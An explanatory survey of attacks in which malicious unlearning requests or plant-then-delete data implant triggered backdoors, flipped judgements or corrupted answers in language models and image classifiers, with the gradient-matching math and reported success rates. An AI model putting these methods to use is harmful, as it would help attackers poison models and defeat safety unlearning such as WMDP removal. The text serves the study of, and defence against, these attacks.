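# Malicious unlearning requests that implant triggered behaviour or biased outputs in language models

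## What is an unlearning request, and who could abuse one?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it stops reflecting some of the data it learned from. An unlearning request identifies the data that the model's provider is asked to remove. It might come from someone whose address appears in a chatbot's answers, a novelist whose books went into the training data, or the provider's own safety team. The examples to remove make up the *forget set*. Most methods also use a *retain set* of other examples to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour during removal.

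Research on unlearning began with privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand deletion of their personal data when, for instance, they withdraw consent or the holder processed the data unlawfully. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, interprets this as implying a need for unlearning, although the article mentions only personal data, not model weights. Copyright is another motive for unlearning. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites similar lawsuits as a reason to remove copyrighted text from a trained model.

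*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes unlearning for a different purpose. It aims to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain that knowledge. The developer decides what to remove and assembles the forget set, without a request from an outsider.

Researchers who study unlearning for privacy and copyright usually assume a service like the one Ren and colleagues outline. A developer releases a model and accepts requests from the public, people who suspect that their data was used in training submit one, and the developer runs the unlearning and releases an updated version. It is less clear how closely real providers follow this process. Developers also have to handle successive requests. Lee and colleagues note that GDPR gives a developer 30 days to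 fulfil a request, so if Bob asks for removal 31 days after Alice, the developer has to process his request on a model that hers has already changed.

According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), most existing unlearning set-ups for language models require the user to supply the forget set, which is the actual text to be unlearned. The paper treats the request as a security-critical interface because the provider then uses that text in a training procedure. It proposes that the user instead give only a minimal pointer to a person or thing, and that the provider work out what to unlearn.

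### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning deletes the data to be removed, called the forget set, and trains the model again from scratch, so the new model has never seen that data. Lee and colleagues regard this as intractable for modern language models, especially when requests are frequent. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model's weights with a short further training run, aiming to match the behaviour of a model retrained without the forget set.

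An unlearning run can be very short. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) required that the work grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set. Their largest removal task covered 400 question-and-answer pairs, which the run went through five times in batches of 32, for roughly sixty weight updates in total.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature up to mid-2026 and found no method that produces the equivalent of a retrained model. Approximate unlearning therefore leaves the model with different weights than retraining would have, and whoever supplies the forget set has some influence over how they differ.

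Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises when behaviour on the retain set drifts, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how heavily that drift counts. In a public service the requester supplies $D_f$ and the provider chooses everything else in the formula.

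Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest forget loss. Ordinary training moves the weights downhill on the prediction loss, which is the penalty for giving low probability to the correct next word. GA moves them uphill on the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(D_f; \theta_t)$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The rule doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, or make the rising loss level off. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that GA alone quickly drives the model's general usefulness to zero and leaves it producing gibberish.

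A retain term limits this to some extent. Maini and colleagues tested a version called gradient difference, which minimises $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$, so that each step raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. They also tested a variant that penalises the model for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. But when they used gradient difference to remove 5% of the subjects in their dataset, scores on the retain set also dropped sharply. Scores on related real-world subjects fell too, while general knowledge held up.

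Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, borrows from methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another. It treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer, without pairing it with a preferred one. As the rejected answer becomes unlikely, training pushes against it less strongly, which slows how quickly the model starts producing gibberish.

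Representation misdirection (RMU), a method from the WMDP work, changes a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them close to their original values on retain-set text.

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments. TOFU contains twenty question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, and the task is to make a model trained on all of them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores six properties, ranging from verbatim recall to how well a method handles successive requests. WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which a model should answer badly after successful unlearning. *Forget quality* is a benchmark's score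 for how well a model has forgotten the forget set, and TOFU computes it by comparing the model with one that never trained on that set.

### Four kinds of attacker

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from unlearning. The Harry Potter books appear to have been removed from a model, which gives an empty or irrelevant reply to a question about them. When the same question follows a short phrase stating the current year, the model gives the correct answer, the Golden Snitch. A tester who does not know the phrase has no reason to try it, so the model passes.

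In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds training data that pairs a trigger with the response they want. Unlearning gives attackers other routes. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) divide the people around an unlearning service into those who contribute training data, those who submit requests and those who only use the model, though one person can hold several of these roles. They also classify attackers by what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, data and algorithms, while a *black-box* attacker knows none of these and has to work from the model's answers. For language models, dividing attackers by what they control is useful because the experiments differ most in this respect.

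In a *selected request*, the most constrained attacker can only choose among genuine training examples, picking them for the side effect of their removal. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can request only the removal of subjects on an eligible list, cannot change the weights, and never names the subject they want to damage. To decide what to request, the attacker can examine the model's internals if the weights are public, or a substitute model from the same family if they are not. The provider may not refuse, since every request looks legitimate.

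In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also study an attacker who selects which training data to have removed. The attacker has white-box access to the model, knows its training data, and searches for a subset whose removal makes chosen answers wrong. They call this an "exact unlearning attack", a confusing name because the attack doesn't involve retraining. They tested it against GA, two versions of GA with a retain term, and RMU.

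A requester who can also change or invent the text has more freedom. In the *altered request* that Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker appends a short sequence of tokens (word fragments) to every example in the forget set, which generally worked better than selection alone. Such requests can succeed because a provider without access to the original training data has trouble telling whether a submitted text was ever in it. Under exact unlearning they would have no effect, because deleting a text that was never in the training data changes nothing.

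The distinction between selecting and altering examples is less clear when the attacker has no access to the training data. In Chen and colleagues' black-box experiments, the attacker picks examples from their own comparable dataset, and the provider unlearns them. Each example may be ordinary text, but the target model may not have trained on any of them, so these results do not show what a requester limited to genuine training data could do.

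In a *plant-then-delete attack*, a data contributor first gets data into the training set and later asks for some of it to be removed. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an attacker who contributes poison samples, which install a backdoor, and mitigation samples, which mask it, so the trained model looks harmless. The attacker then submits a series of requests to delete the mitigation samples, and the backdoor gradually emerges. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because retraining on the remaining data produces a model that has learned from the clean data plus the poison, as the attacker intended. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a variation in which the attacker prepares the attack during training and later requests the removal of clean samples only, so the deletion requests contain nothing suspicious.

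The *unlearning operator* is the party that runs the procedure. Shang and colleagues imagine a malicious company or individual who unlearns something from a model with public weights, then releases the result and claims the data is gone. This attacker controls the dataset, the model and the training objective, so they can put the trigger into part of the forget set and train the model to keep answering correctly whenever it appears. A member of the public couldn't do this by filing a request, because it requires changing the objective as well as the data.

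| Attacker | What they can see | What they can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester who selects genuine data | The model's answers; its internals if the weights are public; in some experiments the training data | Which genuine examples or subjects go into the forget set | The wording of the examples, the retain set, the unlearning method |
| Requester who alters the text | The same | Which examples go into the forget set, and what they say | The retain set, the unlearning method |
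| Data contributor | Their own planted data and the model's answers; more in some experiments | Part of the original training data, and later which examples to delete | The rest of the training data, the unlearning method |
| Unlearning operator | Everything in the unlearning run | The forget set, the retain set, the objective and the length of the run | The tests that other people run on the released model |

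### Three kinds of harm

Liu and colleagues list some attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy and others meant to recover the deleted data. More targeted attacks on language models are harder to notice because they leave most of the model working, and they do three kinds of damage.

Triggered behaviour is the backdoor case, and how much it matters depends on what the trigger restores. Reciting a children's novel on cue would embarrass whoever released the model, but Shang and colleagues also ran their attack on WMDP, where the restored material stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. People who download such a model because someone has certified it as unlearned would be relying on a safeguard that anyone with the trigger phrase can switch off.

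An attack can reverse a model's judgements without a trigger. Chen and colleagues attacked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on tasks such as deciding whether text is positive or negative. They counted an attack as successful only if the final answer was wrong and the written reasoning supported it. They included the second condition because a wrong answer is much easier to spot when the reasoning contradicts it.

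The third harm is corrupted answers about subjects not named in the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a model that, after the provider has correctly removed something else, misstates facts about a commercial brand, describes a demographic group inaccurately or offensively, or gives wrong answers about a medical concept. The model often still answers fluently. An honest user can also cause this harm accidentally by asking the provider to remove a subject that shares internal representations with a sensitive one.

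## How can removing data add a new behaviour?

A language model uses the same weights to answer every question, so an update that removes one example also shifts the answers to unrelated questions. When nobody plans these shifts, many of them cancel out. An attacker can choose examples whose removal shifts the answers all in the same direction.

### One step of gradient ascent

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent (GA) moves the weights along the sum of the forget-set gradients:

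$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_{i \in D_f} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is one example in the forget set. Using the sum instead of the average loss only rescales the step size $\eta$.

Now let $A(\theta)$ be the loss of an answer that the attacker would like the model to give. The lower $A$ is, the more likely the answer. For a small step, $A$ changes by approximately

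$$A(\theta') - A(\theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla A \cdot \sum_{i \in D_f} g_i$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. GA therefore lowers $A$ whenever the dot product of the summed forget-set gradient and $\nabla A$ is negative, which can happen even if the request doesn't mention the attacker's answer or its subject.

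For example, suppose a model has two weights, with $\nabla A = (1, -2)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the attacker can request the removal of any of three examples. Removing example 1 changes the attacker's loss by $0.1 \times (1 \times (-1) + (-2) \times 1) = -0.3$. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

| Removed example | Its gradient | Change in its own loss | Change in the attacker's loss |
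|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | +0.2 | +0.3 |

If $A$ is the negative log-probability of the whole answer, a fall of 0.3 makes that answer about 35% more likely, and an unlearning run repeats the step many times. The effects of examples 1 and 3 cancel, so removing all three examples at once would leave the attacker's loss unchanged. The attacker therefore leaves example 3 out of the request.

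A score that measures only how well the model has forgotten the removed examples is the same for examples 1 and 3. Removing an example raises its own loss by $\eta \lVert g_i \rVert^2$, which is 0.2 for both and does not depend on $\nabla A$.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured dot products of this kind in Llama-2-7B as it unlearned 5% of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. The paper's "G-effect" is the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning objective and the gradient of a performance measure. A negative value means the update harms performance on the data in question. Over about 60 steps of GA, the value for the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000. The value for other data followed a similar course on a similar scale, even though nobody had chosen the forget set to cause damage.

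Wang and colleagues trace the size of these numbers to the logarithm in the prediction loss. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so GA pushes harder against a word as it becomes less likely, and a slight conflict with other data can grow into a large one. NPO's shrinking weight restrains this growth. GA's growing gradients also limit how far ahead an attacker can plan, since the approximation holds for one small step and GA's later steps can be large.

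### Gradient matching

The attacker wants a forget set that makes the model give their preferred answer after unlearning. The unlearned weights depend on the forget set, so each candidate set poses a new unlearning problem. Researchers call this search a *bilevel* optimisation. Solving it directly would mean running the unlearning procedure for each candidate, or differentiating through every step of it.

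Gradient matching replaces that problem with a comparison at the model's current weights. Against GA, the attacker looks for the forget set that maximises

$$\frac{-\nabla A \cdot G_f}{\lVert \nabla A \rVert\, \lVert G_f \rVert}, \qquad G_f = \sum_{i \in D_f} g_i$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the direction in which GA moves the weights and the direction that lowers the attacker's loss fastest. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the example above, the values for the three removals are 0.95, 0 and −0.95.

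The technique comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made small changes to training images so that a network trained on them would misclassify one particular image. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so in that setting the attacker wants the gradient of the altered images to point the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss, rather than the opposite way. They also proved that, if the steps are small enough relative to how well the gradients match, each step the victim takes on the altered data also lowers the attacker's loss. In one test, altering 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness levels per pixel was enough to compromise a standard image classifier.

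Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied gradient matching to unlearning requests in their attack on reasoning models. To save computation, they dropped the division by the gradients' lengths, leaving a dot product. Because the dot product adds up across examples, each training example can be scored separately, and the attacker requests the removal of the most useful ones. The same objective covers altered requests, where the attacker changes the text instead of choosing examples. This lets the attacker look for gradients that the genuine training data doesn't provide.

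Gradient matching should work better on unlearning than on training from scratch. Geiping and colleagues had to anticipate how a network would train without knowing its starting weights. An unlearning run, which may last only a few dozen updates, starts from a finished model, so an attacker who has the weights can compute the gradients at its exact starting point.

### What a retain term can cancel

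Most providers would not use GA alone. The gradient difference method also trains on the retain set, which changes the effect on the attacker's loss to

$$A(\theta') - A(\theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla A \cdot (G_f - \lambda G_r)$$

where $G_r$ is the gradient of the retain loss and $\lambda$ is its weight. The retain term works against the attack when $\nabla A \cdot G_r$ is negative, which means that improving on the retain set makes the attacker's answer less likely. Correct answers to the question under attack should usually have this effect, because a model that gives more probability to the right answer has less left for the wrong one.

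Suppose the attacker requests the removal of example 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. A retain gradient of (3, 3) adds 0.3 to the attacker's loss, which exactly cancels the attack, while example 1's own loss still rises by 0.2. But a retain gradient of (4, 2) is at right angles to $\nabla A$, so the attacker's loss still falls by 0.3, however large $\lambda$ is. If $\nabla A \cdot G_r$ is positive, the retain term lowers the attacker's loss further.

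The retain term is also weak at the start of the run. If the model has already learned the retain set well, $G_r$ is small. For the variant that penalises departures from the original model's predictions, the first retain gradient is exactly zero because the two models are still identical. Once the weights have moved, the penalty opposes only changes that affect predictions on the retain set.

How far can a provider avoid the conflict by choosing the update more carefully? Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, considered a provider who wants a step of length at most $R$ that raises the forget loss by at least $Q$ without raising the retain loss. To a first approximation, they proved that no such step exists exactly when

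$$G_r \cdot G_f > \lVert G_r \rVert \sqrt{\lVert G_f \rVert^2 - Q^2/R^2}$$

Harm to the retain set is unavoidable only if the retain and forget gradients are close to parallel. The more forgetting the provider demands per step, the less parallel they have to be for harm to be unavoidable. A provider can check whether this condition holds before starting. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a related result for individual directions within a weight matrix, which is that where the two gradients strongly conflict along a direction, any update along it that improves one objective worsens the other.

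These results are of limited help against a malicious request. The condition that Chen, Niu and colleagues derive protects the average loss on the retain set, which can hold steady while one answer outside the set changes completely. Adding the attacked question to the retain set would help a provider who knew which question it was, but a well-matched attack would then slow the unlearning, because matching brings the two directions as close to parallel as possible. In the two-weight example, a provider who kept the attacker's loss unchanged could raise example 1's loss at only about a third of the full rate. Gradients over billions of weights probably seldom line up so closely, so the slowdown would be smaller.

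### Why retraining is also exposed

Exact unlearning retrains the model and involves no ascent step, but it can still add a new behaviour. Training fits the model's weights to the data, so removing chosen data changes which weights fit best. If a training set holds six favourable reviews of a film and four hostile ones, someone who gets three of the favourable reviews deleted leaves a hostile majority, and a perfectly retrained model will reflect that.

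Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the effect of such deletions without retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the weights after retraining without example $z$. Applied to the attacker's loss, their approximation is

$$A(\hat\theta_{-z}) - A(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla A(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z; \hat\theta)$$

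This is the GA formula with $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ in place of the step size. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang interpret it as the resistance of the other training examples to the removal of $z$. If changing a weight would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data, removing one example barely moves that weight.

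That resistance can change which examples are worth removing. If $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the remaining data resists movement in the first weight four times as strongly as in the second. With the same three gradients, the removals now change the attacker's loss by $-2.25/n$, $-1.5/n$ and $+2.25/n$. Removing example 2 had no effect under GA but helps the attacker under retraining, so the best forget set for exploiting one procedure may not be the best for the other.

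*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a training example has positive influence on a test loss if giving it more weight raises that loss. The attacker therefore wants to delete examples with positive influence on $A$, which amount to the evidence against their preferred answer.

The derivation assumes that the weights minimise the training loss exactly, and that this loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Language models satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) found that accuracy falls sharply as the number of parameters grows. For a language model, the formula explains why retraining is vulnerable, but an attacker could not rely on it to predict the result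 of a particular request.

The factor $1/n$ also limits what the attacker can do. Deleting a few examples from a huge training set should change the model little, unless those examples are almost the only ones suppressing some behaviour. A plant-then-delete attack creates that situation deliberately, because only the attacker's own masking data keeps the backdoor hidden. Retraining restricts the attacker to behaviour that the remaining data supports, but an approximate unlearning method can move the weights to a point that no training set would have produced.

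### Forget-set words as accidental triggers

The attacks described so far change answers without a trigger, but unlearning can also tie a change in behaviour to particular words, even when nobody intends it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes forgetting as a form of accidental backdoor learning.

Their account is easiest to follow for representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. RMU's forget set has the same structure as the poisoned data in an ordinary backdoor attack. Its words act as the trigger, and the random vector acts as the target response. The forget loss doesn't teach the model to distinguish a question about a dangerous virus from a question about something else that happens to mention the virus.

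The retain loss defends against this by training the model to keep its original activations on ordinary text, but it can only protect against cases that the retain set contains. Dang and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set and specialised material on biology and cybersecurity as the forget set, so the model probably saw few ordinary passages that used forget-set words harmlessly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the retain-set activations during unlearning.

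The model gives wrong or nonsensical answers when a word from the forget set appears. "Backdoor" is a looser term here than elsewhere, because nobody chose the trigger and, as Dang and colleagues point out, the model has not learned a new malicious capability.

They extend the account to preference-based methods such as NPO by arguing that raising the loss on forget-set text amounts to adding noise to the activations. They show mathematically that small random noise raises the expected loss, provided the loss curves upwards around the current activations. This does not establish that every method that raises the loss behaves like noise, so they rely on an experiment to support that claim. In it, both families of methods made one of the model's layers much less sensitive to added noise than before unlearning. They take this as a sign that the layer was already saturated with noise.

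Their main theorem concerns an ordinary question to which someone has added a forget-set word. They assume that the word shifts the unlearned model's activations by a small random amount, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Under that assumption, the model's output also shifts randomly around its usual value, with a spread that grows with the size of the activation shift and with how sensitive the output is to the activations for that question. One prediction from this is that RMU models should become more fragile as the random target vector gets longer, and their experiments showed this trend.

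The evidence for the assumption is a plot of the shifts along their two main directions of variation, where they look roughly normal and centred near zero. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so this is a partial check. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the backdoor account, because if a forget-set word pulled the activations towards RMU's fixed target, the shifts should lean in that direction instead of averaging out to zero. The theorem describes disruption that can make an answer wrong, but it gives an attacker no way to choose the wrong answer.

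To measure the effect, Dang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and replaced one incorrect option in each with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the forget set. The correct option stayed in place, so the change should, if anything, have made the questions easier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score about 25%. The NPO runs included a retain term that penalises drift from the original model's predictions.

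| Model | Unlearning method | Original questions | With the forget-set term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 60.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO | 53.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 58.2 | 27.2 |
| Mistral-7B | NPO | 56.5 | 31.4 |

The unlearned Zephyr models score almost as well on the original questions as the model did before unlearning. When a question includes a single irrelevant term, their scores fall by 9 to 27 percentage points, and several of the models in the table score close to chance. Dang and colleagues conclude from their Zephyr results that RMU and its variants are consistently more robust than preference-based methods, but preference-based methods do better on Mistral-7B.

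When the researchers inserted two-word phrases from the forget set, accuracy fell further for phrases closer in meaning to their source document. The effect also seems to depend on how thoroughly the model has unlearned. On the news articles in the MUSE benchmark, where most runs removed too little, putting forget-set questions in the prompt usually lowered scores on ordinary questions by only a few points. That test is harder to interpret because the same prompts had already cut the score from 64.2 to 51.8 before any unlearning.

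An attacker can exploit this weakness by making everyday words more frequent in the forget set, as Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) did in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*. After a malicious request to unlearn 10% of TOFU with NPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.217 for reproducing correct answers to ordinary questions containing those words, compared with 0.732 after an honest request. Its score on questions without those words stayed at 0.765.

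## What did the earlier attacks on image classifiers establish?

Work on malicious unlearning requests for language models grew out of experiments on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Image classifiers are small enough to retrain many times, so researchers could test attacks against both exact and approximate unlearning. Most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks.

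The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor in an image classifier, testers add the trigger to images from other classes and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

### Choosing the removals and the trigger together

In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied an attacker who contributes ordinary, correctly labelled images and later asks the provider to remove some of them. The training data contains no trigger, so the attacker has to find one that will work on the unlearned model. The attack searches for the trigger and the removal set at the same time, by minimising

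$$\alpha \sum_k L(x_k, y_k; \theta_u) + \beta \sum_k L(x_k + \tau, y_t; \theta_u) + \gamma \sum_j \omega_j$$

Here $\theta_u$ denotes the weights after unlearning, and $x_k$ is one of the attacker's test images, with correct class $y_k$. The trigger $\tau$ is a faint change to the pixels, and $y_t$ is the target class. The variable $\omega_j$ is 1 if the attacker requests removal of their image $j$ and 0 if not. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second falls as the model assigns more triggered images to the target class. The third counts the removals, which the attacker tries to limit because a large request might look suspicious.

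Gradient methods can't search directly over yes-or-no choices, and an attacker with 5,000 images has $2^{5000}$ possible requests. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore let each $\omega_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. They replaced the count with a smooth S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-\eta(\omega_j - 0.5)})$, which is close to 0 when $\omega_j$ is well below 0.5 and close to 1 when it is well above. The search alternates between improving the trigger and the removal set. When it ends, the attacker requests the removal of every image whose $\omega_j$ exceeds 0.5.

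The search also requires calculating how each request would change the weights. The "first-order" unlearning method makes this easy because it is a single step of gradient ascent (GA) with no retain term. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for this method, in percent except for the number of images. The classifier's accuracy was 91.0% before unlearning.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Images removed | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after random removals | ASR after attack | ASR after random removals |
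|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,050 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | about 1,750 | 83.5 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 2.0 |
| 50 | about 2,050 | 78.9 | 85.2 | 92.3 | 1.7 |

The requests covered between 2.1% and 4.1% of the training set. An attacker who owned half the data succeeded most often, but accuracy fell by 12 points, which a provider would probably notice. Random removals also caused about half of that loss, so that half came from the unlearning method rather than the attack.

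The gap in ASR between chosen and random removals is harder to interpret, because the random baseline also used a random trigger. Optimised pixel changes can fool even an untampered classifier, and the paper doesn't report how well the optimised trigger worked before unlearning, so some of the 72.3% may be due to the trigger alone. ASR rose with a larger unlearning step, which suggests that the removals contributed.

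These attackers also knew the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can train an imitation on the model's outputs and use it to plan the attack. With 40% of the data, this gave an attack success rate of 57.0% against a ResNet-18 classifier when the imitation had the same architecture, but only 22.3% when it was a MobileNetV2. Guessing the wrong unlearning algorithm reduced the success rate less, to between 68% and 78%.

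In a second version of the attack, the contributor first adds a faint trigger to a few images of the target class, without changing their labels. With the trigger in 1% of the training images, ASR was 37.4% before any unlearning. An attacker who owned half the data could raise it to 86.3% by choosing which images to remove, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 26.7%. This is better evidence that the choice of removals matters, because the trigger was the same in both cases. An attacker who owned 10% of the data reached 58.4%.

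Liu, Wang and colleagues tested exact unlearning only on this planted version. They used SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. To delete an image, the provider retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With five shards and the trigger in 3% of the images, chosen removals worked better than random ones whether the attacker targeted two, three or four shards. The attacker had to know the shard models and which shards held the attacker's data.

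The version without planted data would probably do worse against exact unlearning, because the retrained model would never have seen the trigger and no ascent step would push it towards the attacker's answer. Any remaining success would have to come from a weakness left by the ordinary training data.

### How plant-then-delete attacks work

In a plant-then-delete attack, the contributor also plants examples that mask the backdoor, and later has them deleted. These masking examples show the trigger with correct labels, so they counteract the poison examples during training.

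Di, Douglas and colleagues, in *Hidden Poison* (2023), give a simple case in which the cancellation is exact. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is $-y f(x;\theta)$, where $f$ is the model's output. For each poison example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds the same image with the opposite label. Together they contribute

$$-y f(x;\theta) + y f(x;\theta) = 0$$

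This holds for any weights, so training proceeds as if neither example were there. Deleting the second example leaves the first at full strength.

Practical classifiers use other losses, and a provider could easily spot identical images with opposite labels. Di and colleagues instead used gradient matching to make both the poison and the cancelling images from correctly labelled images. They used no trigger and aimed to make the classifier mislabel one particular image. When the poison worked, the cancelling images restored the correct answer at least 70% of the time on four network architectures and about 30% of the time on two others.

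*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* applied the design to backdoors, with a small white square as the trigger. The attacker planted 300 poison images and 100 cancelling images in CIFAR-10. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0.45% after the initial training and 77.66% after the provider had deleted all the cancelling images and retrained. Accuracy stayed at about 87%. Most of the rise in ASR came late, since it was 5.24% after half the deletions and 40.17% after 80%.

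*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) uses influence functions to make the cancelling images more effective. These functions can estimate how editing one training example would change the loss on another, as well as the effect of deleting an example. The attacker uses a substitute model to calculate which small pixel changes to the cancelling images would most increase the loss on the poison. In one CIFAR-10 test with 200 cancelling images, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 21.94% to 100% after retraining.

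Approximate unlearning exposed the backdoor less completely than retraining did. Two approximate methods gave attack success rates of 80.44% and 83.60%, and accuracy fell from 93.26% to about 90%. Huang and colleagues also tested the earlier white-square attack against the same two methods, and its success rate was only 50% to 53%. The quality of the cancelling images therefore seems to matter more when the provider does not retrain.

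They also studied a classifier that keeps training on new data, which normally makes a backdoor fade. The attack success rate dropped below 50% about 20 training passes after the planting ended. Deleting the cancelling images at that point revived the backdoor, and the success rate then took about 80 passes to fall below 50% again. An attacker could use this to choose when the backdoor becomes active, even if the provider updates the model in the meantime.

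### Clean and correctly labelled data

Later attacks needed less knowledge of the model or made the planted data look more innocent. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) made cancelling images by adding random noise to images with the trigger and giving them their correct labels, which requires neither access to the model nor a substitute model. Across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, average ASR was 17.89% before unlearning and 99.31% after SISA removed the cancelling images. Attacks on exact unlearning evidently don't need elaborate optimisation, but Alam and colleagues did not test approximate methods. *BadFU* (2025) also generates cancelling images without access to the model, for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

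In these attacks, the deleted images still contain the trigger. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* describes an attack that avoids this clue by requesting the deletion of only unaltered images. The attacker first hides a faint trigger in about 5% of the training data, across the target class and other classes, and leaves all the labels correct. Because the trigger appears in several classes, the model links it only weakly to the target. The attacker then asks for clean versions of the images from the other classes to be unlearned, which weakens the trigger's links to those classes. On CIFAR-10, ASR rose from 28.3% to 78.6% with GA and to 92.7% with Fisher forgetting, which adjusts weights according to an estimate of their importance.

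Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, object that this attack asks the provider to remove records that the attacker never submitted. A provider who checks requests against its training records could refuse these. When they reran the attack with first-order unlearning, its success rate reached only about 40%, whether or not they restricted the requests to genuine training records. The much higher original figures may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

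Their own attack satisfies both conditions. All the planted images have correct labels, and the attacker asks the provider to delete only images they submitted. One neural network generates a faint trigger for each image, and another generates the changes that turn images into cancelling examples. The attacker trains both networks by simulating the provider's training and unlearning on a substitute model. The trigger must not change a clean model's answers, which addresses the doubt about the optimised trigger in the 2024 attack.

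Zhao and colleagues also ran controls to separate the effect of deleting cancelling images from that of unlearning in general. The results, in percent, are for first-order unlearning on CIFAR-10, and each run removed the same number of images.

| Planted data | Images removed | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random clean images | 3.93 | 7.29 | 86.29 |
| Poison only | Random clean images | 60.72 | 83.64 | 85.65 |
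| Poison and cancelling images | Original versions of the cancelling images | 12.67 | 36.78 | 86.84 |
| Poison and cancelling images | 250 cancelling images | 12.67 | 87.87 | 83.24 |

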